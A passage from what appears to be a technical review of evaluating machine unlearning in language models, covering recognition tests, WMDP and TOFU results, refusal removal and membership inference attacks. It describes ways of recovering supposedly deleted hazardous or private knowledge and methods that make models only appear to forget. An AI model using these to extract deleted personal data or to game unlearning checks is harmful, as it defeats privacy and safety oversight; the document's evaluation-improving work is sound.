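A question may also have little to do with the forget set. *SHRED* (2026) reports that for 92.9% of WMDP's biology questions but only 46.1% of its cybersecurity questions, at least one long keyword from the correct answer appears in the documents WMDP supplies for unlearning. Many of these matches were coincidences. A model could therefore forget all of those documents and still answer much of the cybersecurity test.

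### How much an optimized prompt can carry

The text around a question can also supply information. Feng and colleagues estimated how much an optimized string like the one described above could hold. It was 100 tokens long, and the model had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so the string could carry up to

$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 1{,}500\ \text{bits}.$$

Naming one option out of four takes two bits. In earlier work, such a string had produced correct answers to about 55% of roughly 1,300 questions, which comes to

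$$1{,}300\times 2\times 0.55\approx 1{,}430\ \text{bits}.$$

In principle, then, the string had room for all the answers it elicited, so they might have come from the prompt instead of the model's weights. The answers would need less room than this, because guessing already gets a quarter of them right. By a standard result in information theory, hints good enough for 55% accuracy could take as little as 380 bits.

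The string had room for the answers, but the earlier researchers had optimized it on fewer than ten questions, so it couldn't have contained the answers to the other 1,290. Those had to come from somewhere else, such as the model's own knowledge or clues in the options.

Feng and colleagues tried to show that a prompt can add knowledge. They trained a small Llama model on the test until it had memorized the answers, then used that model and seven of the questions to optimize a string. When they put the string before the questions, an ordinary copy of the model improved from 39.9% to 53.8% accuracy. That copy had not undergone unlearning, so the string could not have been undoing suppression. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the copy already knew more biology than its first score showed, and that the string only helped it deal with multiple-choice questions.

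Their recommendation is sensible in any case. Testers should state how much information a prompt may add and report results for several formats side by side. Running the same prompt on a retrained model would also help. If that model's score rises too, the prompt is contributing something besides access to old memories.

### Favorite positions and damaged models

A model that always answers D will score about 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly across the options, and this looks like perfect forgetting. The usual remedy is to change the order of the options. Xia and colleagues put the correct answer in each of the four positions and required the model to choose it at least three times. A model that always answers D is right only once, so it never passes, and a model that guesses at random passes about 5% of the time. They also tested each model on words it could produce unaided,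 and the models recognized 87–99% of them. This check matters because a model that fails on words it clearly knows is having trouble with the test.

Reordering the answer options can also bring back answers that seemed lost. Khan and colleagues trained models on questions with shuffled options, applied unlearning, and then reordered the options. On one set of science questions, the unlearned models correctly answered 25% of the apparently forgotten ones, compared with 6% for a retrained model. Because guessing would also get 25% right, the finding depends on the comparison with the retrained model.

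General damage is harder to spot, because a broken model also scores near chance. Fan and colleagues give an example in which NPO and RMU both moved a model's choice from the correct option, B, to D. When asked to write an answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model wrote a sentence that made no sense as a reply. NPO had reduced the scores of all four letters to similarly low values, so its preference for D meant little. RMU had left the scores closer to those of the original model but changed their order.

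The overall results show a difference similar to the one in this example. NPO and RMU kept comparable scores on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but NPO did much worse on tasks that required following instructions or writing out solutions to math problems. A tester who used only multiple-choice questions for both the retain and forget sets would miss most of that damage.

Khan and colleagues found that damage to a model can reverse the meaning of a low score on the forget set. Of their 234 unlearned models, 64 had fallen below 70% accuracy on the retained questions. Among the other 170, a lower forget-set score generally meant that the model's accuracy was closer to a retrained model's, but among these 64 it meant that the accuracy was further away. The retrained models still answered 77–85% of the forget-set questions correctly, presumably because a capable model can work out many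 of them without having seen them. A model that scored 25% on these questions would have lost far more than the forget set.

Scores far below chance are also a bad sign, because a model has to distinguish the correct option from the others to avoid it more often than a guesser would. Anyone who noticed the pattern could use it to find the answer.

### An example with 200 questions

Suppose a tester writes 200 four-option questions about the forget set. The original model gets 82% right, the unlearned model 34% and a retrained model 31%. Guessing would get 25%.

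The standard error of a guesser's score, which is the typical size of its random variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times 0.75}{200}}\approx 3.1\ \text{percentage points}.$$

The unlearned model is 9 points above chance, or about 2.9 standard errors. A guesser would do that well only two or three times in a thousand tests, so the model is clearly not guessing. But the retrained model isn't guessing either, and it never saw the content. The standard error of the difference between the two models is

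$$\sqrt{\frac{0.34\times 0.66}{200}+\frac{0.31\times 0.69}{200}}\approx 4.7\ \text{percentage points},$$

and the difference of 3 points is only about 0.6 standard errors.

The tester therefore has no good evidence that the unlearned model remembers anything from the forget set, but can't rule out that it does. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +12 points. Learning the forget set raised the original model's score by 51 points, so nearly a quarter of that advantage could remain. Measuring the difference to within 3 points would take about 1,950 questions.

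The tester can compare the two models more precisely on the same 200 questions by looking only at those that exactly one model gets right. Suppose the unlearned model alone is right on 16 and the retrained model alone is right on 10. The difference is still 6 questions, or 3 percentage points, but its standard error falls to about 5 questions. The difference is now 1.2 standard errors from zero, which is still weak evidence.

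Proud and Fram express forgetting as the share of the usable range that a model has lost. The range runs from the original model's score down to a floor. The unlearned model here has lost $48/51$, or 94%, of the range if the floor is the retrained model's score, but only $48/57$, or 84%, if the floor is chance. For film directors, Proud and Fram took the floor from control questions about invented film titles, an easy substitute when no retrained model exists.

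### When recognition is a leak

*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that passing a benchmark does not make information inaccessible, and calls for tests of other ways to reach it. One such way is to give the model a list of possible answers and let it choose. If the model can pick a person's home town from a list, anyone who can write the list can find out the home town, even if the model would never name it without the list.

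Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) proposed in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* that a fact is incompletely deleted if an attacker can obtain a small set of candidates that contains it. They gave three reasons. An attacker may be able to check several candidates, as with attempts at a password. An attacker may also be able to act on all of them at once, such as by harassing someone at every possible email address. Finally, the person who asked for deletion is unlikely to be satisfied if an attack reliably produces a short list that includes their real address.

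In Patil and colleagues' attacks, the candidate answers came from the model. With 20 candidates per fact, just rewording the question recovered 29% of the facts the researchers had tried to delete. In a recognition attack, the attacker supplies the list of candidates and the model narrows it down, so the attack's value depends on how long the list has to be.

Suppose the true answer beats a randomly chosen distractor 99% of the time. It loses to at least one of three distractors at most 3% of the time, so four-option accuracy is at least 97%. But among 10,000 candidates, the answer's expected rank is

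$$1+9{,}999\times 0.01\approx 101.$$

An attacker who took the top candidate would usually be wrong. Results on the four-option test look much more impressive because the test narrows the candidates to four in advance. Picking one item out of 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits of information. A four-option question supplies 11.3 of them, so the model only has to provide two.

Even the average rank can mislead. Two models could each rank the true answer among 10,000 candidates, with the truth beating a distractor in 99% of comparisons and an average rank of 101. Both would score about 97% on four-option questions. In the first model, each distractor has an independent 1% chance of beating the truth, whatever the fact, so the truth almost never comes first. In the second, the truth beats every distractor for 90% of facts and loses to a tenth of the distractors for the rest, so the model reveals nine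 facts in ten outright. A tester who wants to measure a leak therefore has to report how often the answer comes first, or in the top ten, on a list of realistic length.

Lee and Son (2026) tested longer lists in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asking models to find the one misspelled sentence among correct Korean sentences. With easy distractors, EXAONE-4.0-32B scored 99.8% with four options and 71% with a hundred. With a harder mix of distractors, its score fell from 81% to 14%. If each distractor were equally and independently likely to beat the correct answer, the four-option scores would predict hundred-option scores of about 95% and 0.1%. The first prediction is much too high and the second much too low, so a four-option score is a poor guide to performance on a longer list.

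Some of the loss came from the format. In the harder version, EXAONE chose one of the first ten positions 31 percentage points more often than the correct answer appeared there. An attacker who has the model's weights could easily avoid this bias by scoring candidates one at a time, by log-odds or text likelihood. Someone who can only chat with the model gets words instead of probabilities and will find it harder to rank thousands of candidates.

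Recognition is most dangerous when someone already has a strong suspicion. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to 90% of true statements about people and 10% of false ones. If an employer thinks there is a 50% chance that an applicant has a certain illness, a "Yes" from the model raises that probability to 90%. If the employer had instead picked the illness from 10,000 equally likely possibilities, the same answer would raise the probability from 0.01% to about 0.09%, which is too low to be useful on its own.

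The model also has to add something to what the attacker already knows. In Proud and Fram's geography test, a small model proposed the candidates, and it favored the right city so often that the unlearned model's choices were no better overall than the small model's majority answer. This is unsurprising because capitals are public knowledge. A private person's birthplace would be different, because the small model would have no information pointing to the right town.

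Recognition is a serious leak when there are few possible answers, as with a diagnosis, a party membership or a choice between two versions of a procedure, or when someone only wants to confirm a suspicion. It reveals much less when the answer is a phone number, a long passage or a full set of instructions, because nobody can write a useful list of candidates without already knowing most of the answer. An attacker could still try to build up a long answer through a series of small choices, so length protects a secret only partly.

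### A specification for a recognition test

1. Take the questions from the forget set, and keep only those that the original model answers reliably. Check that its score is well above that of a retrained model. Khan and colleagues require a gap of at least 15 points.
2. Write distractors of the same kind, length and plausibility as the correct answer. Run the simple rules for spotting clues, and test a model on the options without the question. Where it succeeds, check whether it used a clue or knowledge of the subject before dropping the question.
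3. Put the correct answer in every position and require at least three correct choices out of four.
4. Score each question by letter and by option text, and add yes/no log-odds for the same candidates. Report how often the model answers in the wrong format, and check the scoring rule against a deliberately wrong answer.
5. Fix plain prompts in advance. Report results from optimized prompts separately, with the length of the prompt and the number of questions used to make it.
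6. Give the same test to a retrained model, or use questions about invented items if there isn't one. Test the unlearned model on the retain set too, including some tasks where it has to write its answers.
7. Report the difference from the retrained model with a confidence interval, and use enough questions to detect a difference that would matter.
8. If the concern is a leak, rank the true answer within the list that a real attacker could write, and report how often it comes first and how often it makes the top ten.

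## What recognition tests have found in unlearned models

The Canada example comes from the most direct evidence so far that a model can lose recall and keep recognition. Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse a set of geography questions, with a plausible wrong place name as a fallback in case the refusal failed. Both copies refused all 159 questions held out of training. But when the researchers ranked candidate answers by yes/no log-odds, the models picked the true answer an average of 90.8% of the time when it was among the candidates, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

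The 90.8% excludes questions for which the small model that supplied the candidates never proposed the true answer. Across all 159 facts, the unlearned models picked the true answer 83.7% of the time, while the small model's majority answer was correct 85.2% of the time. The true answer was therefore on the list for about 92% of the facts (83.7/90.8). With the same lists, the original model would have scored about 89%, less than four points above the small model. Even without unlearning, any large model could have beaten the small one only by a small margin in this experiment. Proud and Fram had also looked at some of the 159 facts while planning the experiment.

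Refusal training may leave recognition intact because choosing a multiple-choice option doesn't trigger a refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues examined ordinary chat models and found that the choice of a letter formed within a few middle layers, while the internal signal that leads to a refusal never built up.

### Two recognition tests that disagree

RMU should be a harder case than refusal training because it disrupts the model's hidden states, while refusal training doesn't try to remove facts. Proud and Fram tried 24 RMU configurations on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, editing layer 9, 18 or 27. In the eight runs at layer 27, accuracy fell to between 0.47 and 0.60 when they ranked the candidates by their probability as completions. When they ranked the same kind of candidates by the probability of "Yes", the true answer came first for every fact they evaluated in all eight runs.

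Both are recognition tests, since the tester supplies the candidates, but a tester would have reported substantial forgetting from the completion ranking alone and none from the yes/no ranking alone. This is possibly because RMU learns to disrupt particular kinds of text, and a yes/no question about a capital may not resemble them closely enough.

All 24 configurations damaged the models' other abilities beyond the limits Proud and Fram had set, so none counts as a successful edit. The damage may explain part of the drop in completion ranking, but it can't explain the perfect yes/no ranking, because general damage should make a model worse at recognizing answers.

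RMU can lower recognition when the developer targets it. In another experiment, on facts about film directors, Proud and Fram kept training until the model had lost at least 60% of its usable range on a four-option ranking test. They also required accuracy on other directors to fall by less than three points and the loss on general text to barely rise. Edits to a single layer met all these conditions in all five runs. Given the geography results, though, a different way of ranking the candidates might have revealed more remaining recognition.

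In another film-director experiment, five specially defended models recognized the right director far more often than they wrote the name, partly because of how the experiment was designed. After Proud and Fram removed the models' refusals, the five wrote the right director for 0–46% of 416 questions, compared with 57–61% for models without the extra defense. They still ranked the true director first among four candidates for 94–99% of a separate set of questions. However, the researchers had only accepted ways of removing refusals that kept this ranking score at 90% or more. They also hadn't tried to restore written recall, so the low written scores may reflect damage from the removal procedure.

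### The same claims in four question formats

Studies use different facts and models, so their results are hard to compare across formats. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* avoids this problem by covering each fact in several formats. The researchers took claims from scientific papers in a public corpus used to train the OLMo models. They had GPT-5 write eight questions about each claim, two in each of four formats, and split the questions into two sets that covered the same claims in different words. They applied unlearning with one set and tested the model on both, reasoning that the model should fail both if a claim was really gone.

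All four formats test recognition. Even the fill-in questions print two possible answers in brackets after the blank. The table shows the results for OLMo-3-7B on computer science claims, after unlearning by gradient difference with the first set:

| Question format | Errors on the first set (used for unlearning) | Errors on the second set (same claims, other wording) |
|---|---|---|
| True/false | 67.3% | 0.0% |
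| Assertion–reason | 50.6% | 17.6% |
| Fill-in with two choices | 38.6% | 17.3% |
| Four-option multiple choice | 15.2% | 6.5% |

The unlearned model still chose the correct option for about 85% of the multiple-choice questions that the researchers had used to make it forget. They also tried NPO and SimNPO, a simpler version that drops the comparison with the original model, each with a retain term. With all three methods, whichever set they used for unlearning, the model made the fewest errors on four-option questions from that set.

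The true/false row may reflect hardly any forgetting, although it appears to show the most. A model that guessed would get 50% wrong, so 67% errors on the first set and none on the second suggest that the model tended to give one answer. In the study's printed examples, the two true/false questions about a claim are one true statement and one false one. If the true statements mostly went into the first set and the false ones into the second, a model could produce both numbers by learning to answer "False". The reverse experiment fits this explanation, since after unlearning with the second set, the model got 49.5% of that set's true/false questions wrong and only 1.0% of the first set's.

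Some of the assertion–reason errors reflect damage to other knowledge. The model that got 50.6% of these questions wrong for the forgotten claims got 61.8% wrong for retained material from the same papers. It had probably got some of the retained questions wrong before unlearning too, but errors on a format it fails this often on retained material are poor evidence of forgetting.

The researchers conclude that current methods mostly suppress particular question forms and leave the underlying claims in place. The four-option results and the drop in errors from the first set to the second support this conclusion. But the second set changed the wording only modestly and kept the same four formats, so it provides little evidence of how the model would handle the claims in ordinary writing.

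Two smaller tests from the same study show real weakening. The researchers put ten four-option questions into all 24 possible orders, and accuracy over the 240 versions fell from 94.6% to 47.5% after unlearning. A preference for one letter can't explain a drop across every order. But 47.5% is still nearly twice the 25% expected from guessing, and accuracy fell far more on these ten questions than on the four-option questions in the table, so they may not be typical. In the other test, the average loss on the correct answers to 50 open-ended questions rose from 1.39 to 2.59. If these are averages per token, each token of the answer became about a third as likely. That would make the model less likely to write the answer, but the test didn't measure what it would write.

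### Questions failed in one order and answered in the others

Khan and colleagues looked for unlearned knowledge that would reappear when they reordered the answer options. Their first attempt found none. After unlearning, models that had learned each question with its options in a single order answered the reordered versions correctly about as often as a retrained model did.

The original models had little knowledge of the content for unlearning to hide, because much of what they had memorized was which letter to choose for a particular printed question. On the 100 forget-set questions, LLaVA and BakLLaVA, two models that handle images and text, scored 18–21 percentage points higher than their retrained counterparts, but this advantage shrank to 5–11 points when the researchers rotated the answer options.

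Khan and colleagues then taught LLaVA each question in several orders. This time most of its advantage carried over to an order it had never seen, which suggests that it had learned the content. After unlearning, they took the questions each model got wrong in the original order and checked its answers in the other orders. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with images, the unlearned models answered 25% of these correctly in every other order, compared with 6% for the retrained model. Guessing wouldn't produce a rate this high, since a guesser would get a four-option question right in three other orders less than 2% of the time.

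The comparison is weaker than the percentages make it look. The retrained model answered 82 of the 100 forget-set questions correctly in the original order, so its 6% must be just one of the 18 it got wrong. A 95% confidence interval for one in 18 runs from almost zero to about 27%. On MMBench, a broader set of questions about images, the same procedure gave 9% for the unlearned models and 7% for the retrained one, which is no real difference.

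The models also failed different questions. The retrained model failed only those it couldn't work out. The unlearned models had been trained towards wrong answers, so they probably also failed some easy questions that a retrained model can answer without having seen them. When an easy question is asked again in a new order, a model may get it right by reasoning. Khan and colleagues could separate reasoning from memory by giving the retrained model exactly the questions that each unlearned model failed.

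The experiment shows that failing a question in one order is weak evidence that a model can't answer it. At the two higher learning rates, every unlearning method had a higher recovery rate than the retrained model, ranging from 7% to 38%.

### When recognition falls too

Some unlearning methods bring WMDP scores close to chance, although the results so far might suggest that recognition usually survives unlearning. When Fan and colleagues applied unlearning to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its WMDP accuracy fell to 28% with NPO and 27% with RMU. In the geography experiment, by contrast, RMU left yes/no recognition perfect.

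A model can score low on WMDP partly because its answers are in the wrong format. The RMU model that Jang and colleagues tested got 15 of its 31 points on the biology questions from credit for malformed answers, so those answers might have hidden a lot of knowledge.

The letter probabilities suggest otherwise, because scores based on them generally tracked the scores from written letters. If the RMU model also scored about 30% by letter probabilities, with about 40% right among the 40% of questions that it answered with a letter, it must have been right on about 23% of the rest:

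$$\frac{30\%-0.4\times 40\%}{0.6}\approx 23\%.$$

That is no better than guessing, although another kind of test might still find some knowledge.

Even the 40% on well-formed answers may not be leftover knowledge, since the *Deep Ignorance* models trained without hazardous biology scored about the same on the full test. The comparison is between different models, but it suggests that RMU had also disrupted knowledge of general biology or the ability to answer such questions.

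Fan and colleagues also had their models answer the WMDP questions in writing. A separate model judged whether each response implied the correct answer, and the share that did is the entailment score:

| Model | Responses that implied the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% |
| ELM | 38% |
| DPO, trained to prefer refusals | 24% |
| RMU | 16% |
| IDK+AP, trained to say "I don't know" while keeping its retained answers | 7% |
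| NPO | 2% |

The RMU model scored close to chance on multiple choice but still wrote responses implying the correct answer for 16% of questions. Two other judges put the figure at 17% and 12%. This gap is the opposite of the one in the geography experiment, since some recall remained when a recognition test found almost nothing. It is uncertain how much of the 16% is hazardous knowledge, because nobody gave the same test to a model that had never learned the material.

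NPO's 2% probably reflects damage as well as forgetting, given its meaningless strings and poor results on general writing tasks.

The methods that train models to refuse fit the geography results better. Fan and colleagues found that, as a group, these methods lowered multiple-choice accuracy less than the other methods did. IDK+AP followed this pattern, but its written score was only 7%, so a tester who relied on written answers would rank it much higher than one who relied on WMDP's usual multiple-choice format.

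### Does multiple choice recover less than other prompts?

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* that multiple choice recovered less supposedly forgotten information than any other kind of prompt they tried. They taught a small Llama model about TOFU's invented authors, applied four unlearning methods, and then asked 40 questions about two forgotten authors, using eight kinds of prompt. One kind was multiple choice, and the other seven reworded or reframed the question. If a prompt failed, another model revised it and tried again.

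A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery. AltPO, one of the four methods, penalizes the forgotten answers, as NPO does, and also trains the model on plausible alternatives.

| Unlearning method | Recovery with multiple choice | Range for the other seven kinds of prompt | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
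| NPO | 47.5% | 60.0–87.5% | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 50.0% | 65.0–85.0% | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 45.0% | 60.0–90.0% | 75.3% |
| RMU | 70.0% | 82.5–95.0% | 84.3% |

The reported finding holds for all four methods, although multiple choice scores only five or six questions out of 40 below the next-lowest prompt. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a constrained answer format may make recovery harder.

The scoring could also produce this result. TOFU's correct answers are full sentences, and the judge's scores had a 0.92 correlation with the word overlap between the response and the correct answer. A model that chose the right option but replied with only a letter would appear to reveal almost nothing by this measure. If that happened often, the low multiple-choice figures would reflect short answers more than failed recognition.

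Gupta and colleagues also don't report a multiple-choice score for the model before unlearning, only its average over all the prompts, 87.5%. If that model already did worse on multiple choice than on the other prompts, the low scores after unlearning would have little to do with forgetting. The study therefore doesn't contradict the geography result, where the researchers scored the model's choice directly.

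The high recovery rates for the other prompts need a similar comparison, which would show how many "recoveries" a retrained model produces on the same prompts. The researchers checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible wrong answer as a recovery. A model that has never seen TOFU can also give answers that share many words with the correct ones. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a blog post that publicized the study in November, emphasizes the gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. SimNPO had a near-perfect forget quality of 0.999 on these two authors but a 74.7% recovery rate. The gap is probably real, but the study doesn't establish its size.

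### Training a model to fail recognition

Once people use recognition tests to judge unlearning, developers can train models to pass them. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, DF-MCQ, which automatically generates multiple-choice questions about a person and trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the options.

The training relies on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In one common form, the divergence between the model's probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ for $K$ options and an even split is

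$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{1/K}=\log_2 K-H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's choice in bits. If a model gives the true answer 70% and three distractors 10% each, the divergence is about 0.64 bits. It falls to zero when all four options have 25%, at which point the model's choice reveals nothing.

Sun and colleagues contrast this with obfuscation, which covers up a fact by teaching the model wrong or irrelevant information. They argue that obfuscation adds knowledge instead of removing it. They report that models trained with DF-MCQ refused more than 90% of the time, and that the models' uncertainty on probing questions was as high as with random choice and much higher than after obfuscation.

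The refusals count in the method's favor, because making the options equally likely doesn't in itself teach a model to refuse. The effect seems to have spread beyond choosing letters. But the models in the geography experiment refused every question and could still recognize the answers. The training also directly rewards equal probabilities over the options, and a model could learn to produce them for this kind of question while keeping the fact for others. In the geography runs with RMU, two recognition tests on the same facts gave very different results.

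An even split between the answer options isn't quite the right target either, because it removes reasonable guesses along with any memory. A model retrained without the data to be forgotten would give a better target for each question, but a developer who had one wouldn't need unlearning.

The cruder "random labels" method, one of six in Khan and colleagues' study, trains a model to choose a wrong option for each forget-set question. It produced the lowest forget-set accuracy at every learning rate, but its scores could fall far below those of a retrained model. On MMBench, the retrained LLaVA model scored 81% on the forget set and 96% on the retain set. At the highest learning rate, the random-label models fell short of these two scores by a combined 149 percentage points, so their own scores must have averaged only about 14%.

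The models scored well below chance, even on questions about knowledge they were supposed to keep. They may have settled on an answer letter that is rarely correct. If they instead learned to avoid correct answers in general, they still use the knowledge to identify those answers, and the training only kept the test from detecting it.

DF-MCQ is gentler because it trains the model to favor no answer rather than a wrong one, but its reported results don't establish whether it erases knowledge. A better test would use formats not used in training, such as yes/no ranking, text likelihood and written answers. If the model matched a retrained model on all of them, that would be much stronger evidence of erasure.

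### Why the gap can run in either direction

The direction of the gap makes sense given how recall and recognition depend on the model's probabilities. Refusal training can make the true answer very unlikely while leaving it much more likely than the distractors, as in the geography experiment. Flattening the options removes the true answer's lead over the distractors, but doesn't by itself make the model unlikely to write that answer when no options are present.

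RMU and NPO have less predictable effects. Fan and colleagues trained both on plain biology text, with no multiple-choice questions, and accuracy on WMDP still fell almost to chance. So a method can affect a format that was absent from the unlearning data, perhaps because it disrupts how the model processes the subject. RMU's effect on geography was much narrower. The results depend on the method, the facts and the layer that the developer edits, as well as the training format.

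These studies also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the format. Proud and Fram used well-known geography, Khan and colleagues used questions that their models had recently memorized, and Fan and colleagues used a broad field of biology. A cleaner experiment would apply the same unlearning method to one model and one set of facts, using a single question format in each run, and then test every resulting model in all the formats. The scientific-claims benchmark already has two questions per format for many of its claims, so most of the material exists. Researchers would still need to balance the true and false statements, add questions that require written answers, and give every test to a model that never learned the claims.

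A good score in the question format used for unlearning is weak evidence of forgetting. A developer who trained a model to refuse should test whether it can rank candidate answers, and one who trained it to give multiple-choice options roughly equal probability should ask it to write out its answers.

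## Recognizing a text as seen, or as deleted

The experiments so far tested whether an unlearned model knows certain facts. The second kind of recognition is whether a model's behavior reveals that a particular text was in its training data. This can matter even if nobody can extract the text from the model. If a hospital trains a model only on the records of its HIV patients, anyone who can show that a patient's record was in the training data learns that patient's diagnosis.

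### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

Training lowers a model's loss on its training texts. The simplest form of membership inference therefore classifies every text with a loss below a set threshold as a member of the training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this on an image classifier, using equal numbers of members and non-members. The attack was right 60% of the time, but it was useless for picking out members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48% were members.

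The trouble is that some examples are easy for any model. A common phrase has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, and an odd sentence may have a fairly high loss even after training. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) deals with this by judging each example against its own history:

1. Train many "shadow models" in the same way as the target model, each on a random half of the data, so that about half of them see any given example.
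2. Record every shadow model's score on the example. Fit one normal distribution to the scores of the models that saw it and another to the scores of those that didn't.
3. Take the target model's score $s$ and divide its probability density under the first distribution by its density under the second:

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

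4. Call the example a member if $\Lambda$ is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose shadow models have an average loss of 2.0 on an odd sentence if they trained on it and 3.5 if they didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both cases. If the target model's loss is 2.3, it lies one standard deviation from the first average and four from the second, so the likelihood ratio in favor of training is $e^{(16-1)/2}\approx 1{,}800$. For a common phrase, the averages might be 1.00 and 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A loss of 1.02 then gives a ratio of about 1.03, which is hardly evidence. A loss threshold would still pick the common phrase first, because its loss is lower.

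### What averages hide

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a real threat.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate, the share of members the attack correctly flags, at a fixed low false-positive rate, the share of never-seen texts it wrongly flags. Suppose a tester has 1,000 members and 1,000 texts the model never saw, and raises the threshold until the attack flags only 10 of the never-seen texts, a false-positive rate of 1%. If the attack still flags 85 members, the true-positive rate is 8.5%, compared with 1% for guessing. Accuracy at this threshold is only 54%, but 85 of the 95 flagged texts are members.

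That last figure depends on having equal numbers of members and non-members. If only one candidate text in a hundred were a member, a flag would be correct about 8% of the time at the same two rates, which is why Carlini and colleagues prefer false-positive rates of 0.1% or less. At a rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the members for one image classifier and 1.4% for a small GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia text. The loss threshold identified essentially none of the member images.

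In image classifiers, a few strongly memorized examples account for most of the membership inference risk, but language models may differ. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) places image classifiers near the heavy-tailed end of the range, but finds that risk is spread more evenly across examples in five GPT-2 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Average risk should be less misleading for such models, although it can still hide unusually vulnerable examples.

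### Forgotten or never seen

After unlearning, the attacker has to distinguish deleted texts from texts the model never saw. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapted LiRA to this task by replacing the shadow models that saw an example with models that saw it and then unlearned it. If unlearning were ideal, these models would give the same scores as models that never saw the example, and the attack would assign every deleted example a membership probability of one half.

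Hayes and colleagues compared the usual kind of attack, which applies one rule to all examples, with their own attack, U-LiRA, which treats each example separately. On image classifiers, the usual attack was more than 78% accurate before unlearning and less than 55% accurate after the two best unlearning methods. U-LiRA generally did better, so the usual attack's low accuracy after unlearning overstated the protection. Unlearning also made some deleted examples easier to detect. With two leading methods, it increased leakage for more than half of the training examples that nobody had asked to delete.

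*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced RULI, a framework with two separate tests. The privacy test measures whether an attacker with only the unlearned model can tell deleted examples from never-seen ones. The efficacy test measures whether a tester can tell the unlearned model's response to a deleted example from a retrained model's response. U-LiRA had used retrained models as the reference for both, even though unlearning also shifts a model's outputs on examples it never saw.

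Naderloui and colleagues also chose their targets deliberately. They used LiRA to find strongly and weakly memorized images, and then varied which ones the model had to forget. The table shows the true-positive rate of the privacy test at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Unlearning method | Random images | Strongly memorized images, deleted alone | Strongly memorized images, deleted along with weakly memorized ones |
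|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, then training on the retain set (GA+) | 7% | 6% | 22.8% |
| Gradient difference (NegGrad+) | 4% | 21% | 18.5% |
| Scrub, which pushes the model away from its original predictions on the forget set | 3% | 5% | 8.5% |
| Pruning, then training on the retain set | 1% | 1% | 1.9% |

A tester who deleted random images would have missed most of the leakage from the first three methods. Forget-set accuracy would not have revealed it either. GA+ and Scrub were almost equally far from a retrained model on that measure (7.75 and 7.5 percentage points), but the attack identified nearly three times as many deleted images after GA+ as after Scrub. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that when a method averages its updates over a batch, the weakly memorized images dilute the change that the strongly memorized ones need.

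The choice of targets seems to matter more than the new test. In a separate comparison using Scrub, U-LiRA's true-positive rate rose from 1.1% to 8.6% when the targets were strongly memorized images, and switching to RULI's test added only three more percentage points. For the pruning method, RULI's privacy test did no better than U-LiRA. Its efficacy test detected 23.3% of the deleted images, compared with 1.4% for the privacy test. The pruned model was therefore not equivalent to a retrained one, but an attacker could learn very little from it about what had been deleted.

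Naderloui and colleagues then trained two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT2-small, to memorize seven-token sequences, and used NPO or gradient difference to remove the sequences. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the privacy test identified up to 54% of the deleted sequences. That rate allows only two false positives among the 250 never-seen sequences, so the true false-positive rate could be close to 3%, but identifying 54% would be a serious leak even then. The experiment needed 60 shadow models, which would be impractical for a large commercial model.

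### When a failed attack proves little

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, object to treating a failed membership inference attack as evidence of forgetting. An ordinary attack learns to separate examples the model trained on (members) from examples it never trained on (non-members), but deleted examples belong to neither group. The model first trained on them and then, under many unlearning methods, trained against them, so the attack may misclassify them.

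The paper derives an upper limit on the attack's error, and this limit rises as the deleted examples become less like the data the attack learned from. The paper claims this proves that the bias is unavoidable, but an upper limit doesn't show that there must be any error. The objection is also weaker against RULI, whose shadow models include unlearned examples.

Sun, Wei and colleagues' alternative, statistical membership inference (SMI), makes no decisions about single examples. It takes the model's internal features for members, non-members and deleted examples, and finds the mixture of the first two groups that best matches the third:

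$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{deleted}}\approx(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{F}_{\text{member}}+\rho\,\mathcal{F}_{\text{non-member}}$$

$\rho$ is the share that the model has forgotten, and its estimate should be 100% for a retrained model. In the paper's main results, SMI-M, the better of two SMI versions, gave 90–94%. The basic version gave 80–91%, LiRA 84–90% and RULI 73–90%. The paper also lists false-positive rates of 0% and false-negative rates of 10–38% for LiRA and RULI. SMI has no such rates because it doesn't classify individual examples.

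Interpreting an SMI score therefore requires a retrained model's score for comparison. Scrub scored 62–78%, and retrained models scored 90–94%, so Scrub's unlearning was clearly incomplete. But a developer who got a score of 90% and had no retrained model couldn't tell whether unlearning had removed everything or left a tenth behind.

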